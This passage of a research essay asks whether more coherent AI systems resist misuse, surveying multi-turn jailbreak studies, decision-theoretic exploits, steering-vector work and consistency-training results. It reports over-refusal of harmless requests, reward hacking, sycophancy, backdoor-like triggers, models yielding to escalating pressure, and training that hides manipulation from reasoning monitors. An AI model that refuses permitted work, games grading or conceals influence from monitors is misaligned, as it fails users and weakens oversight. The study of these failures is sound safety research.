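| GPT-5 mini | +33.1 points | −34.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +59.9 points | −10.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.9 points | −29.5 points |

The most likely explanation is that the earlier answers set different precedents, each making the model more likely to do the same kind of thing again and less likely to do something different. A model that has explained how to make one substance has already done the kind of thing the user asks for next. But if it has listed the services advertising agencies offer, it has only stated facts, and criticising a particular agency would be a change of role.

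That explanation also fits Jordan's finding that the warm-up had no effect, or a slightly positive one, on requests from the public collections. If conversation alone made models more cautious, compliance should have fallen there too. However, neither study varied the kind of earlier answer while keeping the final request the same. The requests also differed in harmfulness and subject, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

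### Consistency within a conversation against invariance across contexts

If models do follow their own precedents, the word "consistent" covers two properties that can conflict. Consistency within a conversation means acting in line with what the system has already said or done in the same exchange. Invariance across contexts, by contrast, gives precedent no weight of its own. For a request *r* and two conversation histories *h*₁ and *h*₂ that give the same information about the user and the likely harm, invariance requires:

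Pr(comply | *r*, *h*₁) = Pr(comply | *r*, *h*₂)

Suppose *h*₁ contains an answer to a similar request and *h*₂ contains a refusal. A model that follows precedent tends to comply after *h*₁ and refuse after *h*₂, so it violates the equation. It can follow precedent and satisfy the equation only if its precedents never change the answer it would give with no history. The user has a lot of influence over the history, and so can steer a model that always follows precedent.

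The system that climbed to level 6 was consistent in this local sense. After giving four pieces, it could find no important difference between the fourth and the fifth. A system following the rule on the total also considers the conversation, but only to determine what the user can now do. It doesn't treat having agreed earlier as a reason to agree again. If anything, a user who works upwards one level at a time gives the system some evidence of a bad purpose, and so a reason to become more cautious.

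This complicates premise 4, the claim that a coherent system with the same benign aims would resist misuse better. Invariance would make staged requests in one conversation less useful to an adversary, but consistency with earlier turns could make them more useful. Developers have good reason to want consistency with earlier turns, since an assistant that contradicts itself is irritating and unreliable. Making a model "more consistent" could therefore make it harder or easier to misuse, depending on which property improves.

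Following precedent can also protect a model, because one refusal may lead to another. Jordan cites work by Singhania and colleagues in which attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but in only 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. That comparison is observational, so the models may simply have refused requests they would have kept refusing anyway.

### Whether models follow their own precedents

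The best direct evidence comes from factual questions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then offered advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. They showed the model its first answer in some conversations and hid it in others.

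Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The model wasn't just copying the visible answer, because in a simpler task it changed the answer 74.5% of the time when researchers replaced its first answer with an obviously wrong one. Its tendency to stick with a visible answer depended on the answer being its own. When the researchers told it that the answer came from a different model, it changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

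*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) found something similar with opinions. GPT-4o's opinion moved closer to the position of an essay it had just written, and moved further when the prompt appeared to let it choose which essay to write. The essay's presence in the conversation may explain some of the shift, but not why the apparent choice increased it.

Neither experiment involved harmful requests, but Meincke and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison using requests that were harmful. In their published example for reciprocity, both prompts include information about an easier, related substance, but the user supplies it instead of the model. Compliance averaged no more than 31% in either version of that test, far below the 83% that followed the model's own answer about an easier substance. This suggests that having related material in the conversation isn't enough to produce the higher rate.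 However, the prompts also differed in other ways, and the large gaps between the control conditions show how much such differences can matter.

Other evidence counts against a general drive for agreement. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied 22 models with published weights, using 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions about things such as chess. He fixed a model's first answer as yes or no and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about the same thing. The first answer affected the second in every model, but often pushed it the opposite way. A "yes" made another "yes" more likely in all the pairs for one small model but in only 12% for another.

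Pushing the opposite way can be consistent. Someone who calls chess a sport might sensibly become less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But in the model with 12%, the share rose to 81% when Armstrong changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, from answering a survey to being a helpful assistant. The logical relations between the questions had not changed, so avoiding contradiction can't explain the reversal.

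Jordan's results on refusals are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis. If models merely repeated their earlier decisions, they should be less willing to grant a small request after refusing a larger version of it than after refusing something unrelated. All nine models were more willing. Jordan's account of scope can explain this for opinions, since the smaller request may fall outside the earlier refusal. But the account fits whether a refusal makes a model more or less willing to grant the next request, so it needs an independent test. Jordan proposes giving a model the same refusal with and without an offer to do something smaller, then checking whether the offer changes its next answer.

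Persistence can also overcome an initial refusal. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that refused at first became more likely to comply as a simulated user kept trying. For one prompt, the share of safe replies from a Llama model fell from nearly all to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. The user's messages generally became safer over time, so increasingly blatant requests don't explain the decline. The paper suggests that partial concessions remained in the conversation and made further ones more likely. This fits the precedent hypothesis but doesn't explain why the model made its first concession after refusing.

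*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a different explanation for gradual escalation. By the end of the conversations it examined, the models' internal representation of a harmful reply lay closer to their representation of harmless text. When the researchers removed the earlier turns, the representation changed markedly. The earlier turns may therefore work by making the reply look harmless to the model, even if the model isn't following a precedent.

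An experiment could separate these explanations by leaving the text of a staged conversation unchanged but telling the model that another system wrote the earlier replies. If compliance fell to the cold rate, as the effect did in Kumaran and colleagues' test, the model would have been complying to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. If compliance stayed high, the conversation's content would be the cause, and making the model less attached to its earlier answers would do little to prevent misuse.

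## Ways to misuse a coherent system

Even if a system gave the same answer however a request was worded or ordered, an outsider could still target its beliefs, its aims or the way it weighs risks. According to Premise 4, a coherent system would resist misuse better than an inconsistent one with the same benign aims, so it matters how well coherence protects against these approaches.

### False or selected evidence

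A coherent agent acts on its beliefs, so someone who controls its evidence can influence its actions. The thief who posed as a locksmith did this by lying, but lying isn't always necessary. Park (2026) notes in *Behavioural feasible set* that economists have studied how a sender can steer a receiver by revealing information selectively or by designing the signals the receiver sees.

Suppose a system guards a parcel depot and releases a parcel if there is at least a 50% chance that the person asking owns it. Of every 100 people who ask, 30 are owners, so without further evidence the system releases nothing. A dishonest contractor designs an identity check and tells the system exactly how it works. All 30 owners pass, and so do 30 of the 70 impostors. Anyone who passes now has a 50% chance of being the owner, so the system releases 60 parcels, half of them to impostors, even though it has applied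 probability correctly and broken no coherence axiom.

Coherence limits the damage. At least half the people who receive a parcel must be owners, so no check that the contractor describes honestly could release more than 60 parcels. A system that treated any passed check as almost proof of ownership might release all 100. But the limit disappears if the contractor lies about how the check works and the system has no reason to doubt him. Coherence doesn't prevent that deception, and a second, independent check would be more useful.

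### Bribes and threats

An outsider can also change what the system stands to gain or lose. A system with no harmful aims may still have other goals, such as getting computing time or succeeding at its assigned task. If it gives harm no weight, a small bribe could be enough to get it to do something harmful.

A system that does give weight to harm is harder to bribe, but the continuity axiom implies that it can still be bribed if the risk is low enough. Suppose it prefers a bribe to nothing, and nothing to a disaster. It must then prefer some gamble between the bribe and the disaster to getting nothing. If it counts the disaster as a million times as bad as the bribe is good, it will take the bribe at any risk below about one in a million. An outsider who makes a million offers just under that threshold has about a 63% chance of causing the disaster, and the system would consider the whole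 series worthwhile.

An agent that refuses every risk of disaster, whatever it is offered, violates the continuity axiom, but nobody can bribe it into accepting a small risk. In this respect, coherence makes an agent easier to misuse. However, most actions carry some minute risk of disaster, so an agent that refused them all could hardly do anything. A fixed rule against particular acts would be more practical.

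Threats work differently, because they exploit a system's concern for people. A blackmailer can say that he will hurt a hostage unless the system helps him, which would not move a system that was indifferent to the hostage. Suppose helping him would do 3 units of harm and the threatened act would do 10. If the system chooses the less harmful option once the threat is made, it helps him. But if he had known that it would refuse, he would have had little reason to make the threat. A known policy of refusal can therefore lead to less harm than choosing the less harmful option each time.

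The axioms don't settle whether an agent should evaluate single acts or whole policies. Casper describes agents that reconsider their plans whenever their situation changes, and so fail to follow policies they would have chosen in advance. He argues that common methods of reinforcement learning, which reward an action for what follows it, make systems more likely to do this.

Some blackmail works without a threat. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses one example, Evidential Blackmail. In one version, an honest and reliable predictor writes to an agent that fears a hidden scandal. The predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay him, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. An agent that satisfies the axioms will still pay if it follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, because paying would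 show that there was no scandal. But the payment can't prevent a scandal that has already happened, and an agent that never pays saves its money.

### Obedience

A system whose settled aim is to do whatever its current user asks can satisfy every axiom. It is even invariant across contexts, because it grants a request however it is worded. It has no harmful aims of its own, but it isn't benign in the sense the argument requires, because it doesn't refuse plainly worded harmful requests. Premise 4 assumes benign aims, so this system isn't a counterexample to it, but it does show how much the premise depends on that assumption.

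A system that obeys every order would do more harm in a criminal's hands than one that refused a fifth of its orders for no good reason, so in this case coherence makes misuse worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) raises a related concern about making a model's existing bad habits more consistent.

Developers want some obedience, particularly when they need to correct a system or turn it off. Casper sets out five conditions for this property, called corrigibility. The system must carry out the correction when someone presses a certain switch, must not try to prevent or cause the press, either directly or through other agents, and must otherwise behave normally. None of the conditions concerns who presses the switch. An outsider who gained access to the switch would get the same cooperation as the developer, so protection depends on securing it.

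### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money than it contains. When his victim doubts him, he raises the amount until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes the expected gain exceed the loss.

Someone could misuse an AI system through a version of Pascal's mugging, in which the mugger asks for a harmful favour instead of a wallet and promises to save lives in return. Suppose the system considers the favour as bad as ten deaths and thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. If he promises to save 100 billion lives, the expected gain is 100 lives, which outweighs the ten deaths, so the system complies.

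A coherent system can lower the probability below one in a billion as the promise grows. If it thinks a promise ten times as large is a tenth as likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. This belief is sensible, since he can name a large number as easily as a small one, but the axioms don't require it.

A limit on how much the system values any outcome also helps. Casper discusses the St Petersburg game, in which a prize starts at $2 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, until the first tails ends the game. The expected prize is:

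(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, so an agent that valued every dollar equally would pay any finite price to play. If the prize stopped growing at about $1 million (2²⁰ dollars), the game would be worth only $21 to that agent.

Coherence can help here. If the game had infinite value, even a tiny chance of playing it, with any bad outcome otherwise, would be better than a modest sum for certain. The continuity axiom requires some such gamble to be worse, so the game can't have infinite value. An agent that satisfies this axiom even for gambles with infinitely many outcomes must therefore limit how much it values any prize. But if that limit were a trillion lives, the mugger could still promise enough to exploit the agent.

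Another defence is to ignore any chance below, say, one in a million. This violates the axioms but stops the mugger. But an outsider could then divide a serious risk into pieces too small for the system to count.

### A game against a predictor

Casper's predictor, which puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to pick and $3 in the other, beats a causal decision theorist whatever the agent believes about the prediction. Let *p* be the agent's credence that the predictor expected it to pick box A. Causal decision theory then values the boxes as follows:

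- Box A: *p* × (−1) + (1 − *p*) × 3 = 3 − 4*p*
- Box B: *p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 4*p* − 1

The two values always add up to $2, so the better box always looks worth at least $1.

| *p* | Value of A | Value of B | Agent picks | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.60 | −$0.60 | A | −$1 |
| 0.5 | $1.00 | $1.00 | Either | −$1 |
| 0.9 | −$0.60 | $2.60 | B | −$1 |

The agent goes wrong by holding *p* fixed while it compares the boxes. Its choice can't change what is already in them, but it reveals what the predictor expected. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes this into account, values each box at −$1 and doesn't play. The axioms constrain how an agent ranks gambles, but they don't settle which probabilities it should assign to its own acts. A causal decision theorist therefore loses this game and an evidential one pays the blackmailer, though neither breaks an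 axiom. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a third theory to correct the failings of both.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who charges $1 for either of two boxes and puts $3 in each box she expects the buyer not to take. If her prediction is right 75% of the time, the buyer expects to gain at least $0.50 but loses $0.25 on average. The day before the sale, she offers to cancel it for $0.20. The buyer can foresee that he will buy a box and lose money on average, so he pays. He has accepted a certain loss, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

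Any accuracy above 50% is enough if the seller adjusts the prize. At 55%, she could put in $2.10 and make about five cents per sale. The buyer could defend himself by tossing a coin that she can't predict, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that she could leave the boxes empty whenever she sees him toss one.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the argument uses a poor version of causal decision theory. In the version he prefers, a choice must still look best at the moment the agent makes it, and buying either box fails this test. The agent should stay undecided, and it makes a profit if the seller can't foresee how the indecision ends. If she can foresee it, Schwarz thinks the theory may give no answer. This defence still relies on the agent being unpredictable, which is difficult for a language model because anyone with a copy of it can run the same request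 in advance.

In these games, the agent loses only its own money. Predictability could also let an outsider harm other people, for instance if attackers could work out which road a system would choose for an aid convoy.

### The alignment paradox

In their opinion column *The AI Alignment Paradox* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), West and Aydin argue that teaching a model good values may make it easier to turn against those values. A model has to learn what is bad to learn what is good, they reason, and once it represents that distinction separately from everything else, someone may be able to reverse it while leaving the model's abilities intact. A clear sense of good and bad isn't the same as coherence, but the argument similarly implies that a more orderly system can be easier to misuse.

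The column describes three routes: changing the model's internal state, changing the prompt, and using a second model to rewrite the answers. The third leaves the original model's behavior unchanged, because the second model edits its good answers afterward. West and Aydin report no experiment beyond a short example with ChatGPT. For the claim about prompts, they cite *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023).

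Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Leaving out some smaller terms, the length of adversarial text that is enough to bring out the bad part is:

length ≈ log(1/α) / β

Here α is the bad part's share of the mixture and β measures how sharply it differs from the good part. Safety training lowers α, which lengthens the text an attacker needs. But for the two behaviours tested in Llama 2, β was about five times as large after training as before, which shortens the text. If α started at 1 in 100, it would have to fall to 1 in 10 billion to keep the length the same.

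This is thin evidence for the paradox. Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins for the badly behaved part of a model, and they found that the model without safety training was easy to provoke. They call the idea that training makes bad behaviour more accessible an "open conjecture".

Later studies bear on the claim about internal states. Researchers can often steer a model towards a behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models on 38 datasets. Steering changed a model's multiple-choice answers more when its activations separated examples of the behaviour more cleanly from examples of its opposite (correlation 0.76). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that cleaner separation predicted more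 successful steering.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship across 50 behaviours in one Llama model (correlation −0.045). The results may conflict because the measures differed. Bas and Novak used the size of the gap between the two sets of examples and graded free-form writing, while Bhattarai and Alhanai divided the gap by the spread within each set. These studies compared different behaviours and did not test whether safety training makes a given model easier to steer. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, and someone with full access could retrain the model instead.

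Park's experiment does compare a model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training, and the result goes against the paradox. He gave it 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is legal but rising, then added pressure from shareholders, a crisis or competitors. The pressure reversed 20 of the model's 30 initially cautious choices before training and 5 of 57 afterwards. It reversed 15 of 60 for GPT-5 mini and 1 of 60 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

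Part of the difference arises because the untrained model's decisions were close. In the dilemmas that counted, it chose the cautious option 58% of the time on average, compared with 92% after training. Park also used simple, fixed forms of pressure, while an adversary would search for the most effective one. The protection was also uneven, as GPT-5 mini never gave way on physical safety or honesty but gave way in seven of nine cases about the welfare of third parties, who are the usual victims of misuse.

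A model can also know how aligned and misaligned AIs differ without being easy to push into misaligned behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time as a harmless assistant and 99% of the time when researchers asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The 99% result shows that the model could describe bad behaviour, which a good safety reviewer must also be able to do.

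Aydin, West and other colleagues have since proposed a remedy in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025). They suggest including values in a model's training data from the start, so that the values are harder to separate from the model's skills. They haven't tested the idea.

### Whether erratic behaviour protects

If orderly systems are easier to direct, an erratic one might be less dangerous when someone tries to misuse it. This is most plausible for long tasks. Suppose a harmful project takes 50 steps and the system does each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all 50 without a mistake is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

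Retrying largely removes this protection if the outsider can recognise a failed step and repeat it.

| Reliability per step | Chance of 50 correct steps in a row | Average attempts if he can repeat failed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 63 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 56 |
| 99% | 61% | 51 |

At 90% reliability, he needs only about six extra attempts. Erratic behaviour therefore protects people mainly when mistakes are hard to spot, when a failed step can't be undone, or when failures attract attention. If each failure had a 50% chance of alerting someone who would stop the project, his chance of finishing would fall to about 7%. Most of that protection comes from monitoring, since without it he could keep trying until he succeeded.

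The attack can also make a system less useful. When Bas and Novak pushed their model towards a behaviour, its average relevance score fell to 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 with an ordinary prompt. A model whose output strays from the request is a poor tool for a long project, though a single reply may still do harm.

Goldstein thinks people could money-pump a dangerous AI even if it knew it was incoherent. But relying on erratic behaviour to prevent human misuse would also hurt honest users. They have as much reason as criminals to want a system that can finish a long task, so developers will keep trying to make their systems more reliable.

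## Whether training for consistency makes misuse harder

Making a system more reliable may also make its refusals more reliable. Consistency training aims to do this directly by training a model to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to the plain one. Most experiments on misuse measure how much an existing model's answers vary. With consistency training, researchers can change that variation and then attack the model. The results are therefore the closest thing to a test of premise 4, the claim that a coherent system with the same benign aims would resist misuse better.

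### Training on outputs and training on activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two methods on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. They produced several disguised versions of each harmful request in a public collection. They paired each disguised version with the plain request and kept the pair only if the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused.

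The output method uses the model's own refusal of the plain request as the correct reply to the disguised one. Training makes each word of that refusal more likely when the model reads the disguised request, and one pass through the examples is enough. James Chua and others devised the method earlier to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

The activation method works on activations, the model's internal representation of the text. Irpan and colleagues first checked that the idea could work. They gave a small Gemma model questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, but overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Nobody can do this for real attacks, because it requires knowing the plain version of every disguised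 request. The activation method instead trains the model to produce the plain version's activations by itself. For each position *t* in the prompt and each layer *l* of the network:

loss = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*(altered prompt, *t*, *l*) − *h*₀(plain prompt, *t*, *l*)‖²

Here *h* are the activations of the model being trained, and *h*₀ are those of the original model, which stay fixed as a target. The loss is the average squared distance between the two and does not depend on replies. It reaches zero when the model processes both prompts identically. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

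### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two collections of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and the percentage of harmless requests that the model still answered. In the last row, the model was trained on replies from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered |
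|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 93.8 |
| Activation method | 52.2 | 24.0 | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| Output method | 2.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Older model's replies | 11.2 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 85.1 |

The output method cut average attack success by about 90%, but reduced answers to harmless requests by only about 20%. Random refusals would have reduced both by the same proportion, so the model did learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Still, it refused about one harmless request in four, compared with one in sixteen before training. This probably overstates the effect on ordinary users, since the 191 harmless test requests sounded harmful. Irpan and colleagues also left out the examples that developers usually add to discourage needless refusals.

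The activation method had a smaller effect on both measures. With the two methods combined, attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests, almost the same as with the output method alone.

Training a model to give more consistent answers can make its internal processing less consistent. In a separate experiment on sycophancy with a small Gemma 3 model, this training made the answers to plain and altered prompts more alike but moved their activations further apart. In Gemini, training for consistent answers helped far more against jailbreaks than training for consistent activations.

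### What the experiment isolates

The experiment is close to the comparison in premise 4 because the standard of behaviour comes from the model itself. The model already refuses these requests when they are stated plainly, and training extends those refusals to the disguised versions.

Because of the filter, however, every correct reply in the training set is a refusal. A model can satisfy such training by learning to recognize the request behind the disguise, or by refusing anything that looks disguised. There are signs of the latter, since the answer rate on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Some extra caution may be reasonable, because a disguise is weak evidence of a bad purpose. But invariance across contexts would also require the model to answer a harmless request whether or not it is disguised, and the training contained no pairs that taught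 this. Adding such pairs would make a better test.

Training the newer model on the older model's replies teaches it to refuse disguised requests without teaching it to copy itself. This gave most of the protection that the output method did, and the model answered more harmless requests. On both Gemma 3 models, however, it lowered attack success further than the output method did, and the models answered fewer harmless requests. Much of the improvement may therefore come from practice at refusing disguised requests, as the explanation based on gaps in training would predict. The comparison isn't decisive, because learning to refuse disguised requests also makes the model's decisions more consistent, whichever model wrote the refusals. Still, the drop from 67.8% to 2.9% supports premise 4 less than it seems to.

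Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume good behaviour on the plain prompt. Without a filter for this, the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe.

### Starting from a model with a fault

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested that possibility. The researchers trained open models of various sizes to misbehave in four ways, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were the output and activation methods. In the other five, the model wrote its own training examples, for instance by producing three replies and keeping the one it gave the highest probability.

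The faults were:

- reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded;
- emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour that follows training on something narrow, such as reckless financial advice;
- reliance on a misleading shortcut, in this case when rating restaurant reviews;
- sycophancy, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer, all methods | Average change, activation method | Average change, output method |
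|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Misleading shortcut | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

The researchers argue that reward hacking takes many forms, so a model seldom does it the same way twice, and training for consistency removes it. Sycophantic replies, however, follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. When a fault already appears however the prompt is worded, training for consistency strengthens it.

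This is the opposite of what Irpan and colleagues found for sycophancy, seemingly because the models started out differently. Their models usually answered plain questions honestly, while the faulty models were often sycophantic even on those. The starting point also mattered within the Llama family. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in models without assistant training but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the versions Meta had already trained as assistants.

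Not all of the improvement came from consistency. When the researchers trained each model on a single one of its own replies to each prompt, without selecting for agreement, reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment fell in 80%. Sycophancy didn't rise. But reward hacking fell by only 7.1 points on average, so this kind of training can't explain the much larger falls under the output and activation methods.

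The most worrying result for misuse is that the faulty models became more useful to people making harmful requests after consistency training. On StrongREJECT, a test that scores replies from 0 (useless or refused) to 1 (specific and convincing), their average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The low initial scores don't prove that the models were refusing, because vague replies also score badly, and the extra training may simply have made damaged models more fluent.

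### Practising on the model's own replies

The output method fixes its examples before training begins, so a model may learn the examples by heart and miss new disguises. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model practise on its current replies instead. At each step, it answers the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain prompt and works out how likely it would have been to write each word of that answer. For each word *y*, given the words before it, the training signal is:

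δ = log P(*y* | altered prompt, model in training) − log P(*y* | plain prompt, frozen copy)

If the model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.05, then δ = log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the word less likely. A reply that starts to go along with a disguised request is penalized on many words, because the copy sees the plain request and would have refused it.

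Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it for success. Each attacker then had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests it had not been trained on. The table shows the percentage of these requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | No consistency training | Output method | Practice on own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
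| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The average attack success rate against the output method is about 10% in these figures, though the paper's abstract implies 13%. Either way, the method looks much weaker here than against a fixed list of attacks, none of which worked on Qwen3-4B. An adversary who can search finds attacks that a fixed test misses, so premise 2, that adversaries can find and use the irrelevant features, is harder to defeat than fixed tests suggest. Practice on the model's own replies made it far more resistant, with no successful attacks in 83 requests. However, the true success rate could still be about 4%, and the attacker was a small model.

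The output method's zero for gpt-oss-20b is less impressive than it looks, because the same training cut the model's score on a set of maths problems from 90.6% to 6.8%, leaving it of little use to anyone. The model still scored 88.4% after training with the newer method, in which it practises on its own replies. But the newer method also lowered other models' scores by amounts that are hard to call minimal. Qwen3-8B's maths score fell from 80.8% to 59.2%, and Qwen3-4B's score for following instructions fell from 84.3% to 68.4%.

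For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues again trained on harmful requests that the original model refused. Their comparison shows that one way of spreading refusals works better than another, but it can't isolate how much of the protection comes from consistency itself.

### When consistency in one respect backfires

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the output method on five open models and found almost no average benefit against jailbreaks. Attack success went from 35% to 36% on ClearHarm, stayed at 23% on a second collection and rose to 25% on a third. Irpan and colleagues had cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on one of the same models, Gemma 3 27B, from 76.4% to 11.0%. The later study had only 65 to 175 suitable requests per model and adjusted a small add-on instead of the model's main weights, which may account for the difference.

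Gautam and colleagues also matched the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. This lowered average attack success on ClearHarm to 27%, but in Qwen3-4B success rose from 6% to 27%.

Gautam and colleagues got their most instructive result from a problem unrelated to misuse. Gemma 3 27B starts to write as if it were distressed after a user repeatedly rejects its work. They used the output method to make it reply as calmly after many rejections as it would have without them. This cut the average distress score on one set of puzzles from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10, but it also raised attack success on ClearHarm from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which helps with a frustrated customer but not with someone who wants a dangerous answer.

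The model had become more consistent in one respect but much easier to misuse. Training the same model on jailbreaks reduced the influence of users' wrong suggestions by more than half, but attack success rose slightly, to 51%.

A test of hidden triggers gives better evidence that consistency itself can make misuse harder. Developers sometimes limit the damage from bad training data by pairing it with an instruction that describes the bad behaviour. The model then behaves well by default, but anyone who restores the instruction can bring the bad behaviour back. In three models, restoring it produced bad behaviour in 28.9% to 40.4% of replies. Gautam and colleagues used about 200 examples to train each model to answer with the instruction as it did without it. Misbehaviour fell to nearly zero, and close paraphrases of the instruction also lost most of their effect.

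Here the correct replies were ordinary answers, so the model couldn't succeed by learning to refuse. The same amount of ordinary training removed only part of the problem, so extra training can't be the full explanation. The test measured harmful answers to innocent prompts and didn't include requests for help with a crime. But an outsider could have used the trigger to steer the model, and making the model consistent with its good default behaviour nearly removed the trigger's effect.

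### Influence that the model no longer mentions

When a model reasons in writing, a monitor can check that reasoning for signs that a user has manipulated the model. The output method may remove some of those signs because it trains the model towards a reply generated from a prompt without the manipulation. That reply never mentions the manipulation, so training penalises any mention of it.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, looked for this in two small models. They trained the models to ignore arguments for a wrong answer, then tested them on hard multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading cue. When adding a cue switched the answer to the wrong option it favoured, models trained with the output method mentioned the cue much less often than before training, even if the training had not included that kind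 of cue. Control models, trained the same way but only on plain questions, mentioned it about as often as before.

Chance probably doesn't fully explain why models mention the cue less often after training. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so if training removes most of the cue's real influence, a larger share of the remaining switches will be accidental, with no influence to mention. But Imran and colleagues tested another method that reduced the influence of unfamiliar cues at least as much, and mentions of those cues didn't fall significantly.

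Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the final choice. The model answers each version of a question 128 times. If *p* is the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present, and *p*₀ is the share that pick the same option when it is absent, each answer to the altered prompt earns:

reward = −(*p* − *p*₀) × (*T* − *p*)

*T* is 1 if that answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With *p* at 40% and *p*₀ at 5%, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that resists it earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The reward approaches zero as the two rates converge. It doesn't depend on what the model says about the cue before answering. The method needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for the output method, but it takes more computing power overall because it generates so many answers.

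This study did not test either model on harmful requests. If the effect carries over to such requests, the output method could make attacks succeed less often but make the successful ones harder to detect. That would be a bad tradeoff for a developer who relies on monitoring, particularly since models in the persuasion experiments complied less when they noticed a tactic.

### Which answer becomes the standard

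All these methods pull a model's answers towards some reference, and the choice of reference matters more than the pull itself. The invented model complies with five phrasings of a harmful request 2, 2, 5, 10 and 61 percent of the time. If the plain request is one of the 2 percent phrasings and training spreads that rate to the rest, an adversary's best chance falls from 61 percent to 2 percent. If the plain request is the 61 percent phrasing, the same training gives casual users a 61 percent chance too, whichever phrasing they use. Training towards the average would make the rate 16 percent for every phrasing.

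Rate matching allows a developer to use the lowest compliance rate as the reference. This suits harmful requests, but with harmless ones it would spread every needless refusal to other wordings of the same request. Someone still has to decide which requests are harmful, because consistency training can only extend that decision to new wordings.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of premise 4. Invariance to irrelevant wording makes misuse harder when the model already refuses the plain request and training also preserves its answers to harmless requests in unusual forms. These studies hardly tested consistency within a conversation, so they don't support the same claim about it. Only one cue in Imran and colleagues' tests spanned two turns. It attributed a wrong answer to the model and then asked the model to explain its reasoning. After training with the output method, gpt-oss-20b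 became more likely to stand by that answer. A model can thus learn to ignore other people's opinions while becoming more likely to stand by what it seems to have said itself, and a staged sequence may exploit that tendency.

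## How much harm a steered system can do

Consistency training can lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but the harm from misuse also depends on how often people try and how much damage each success does:

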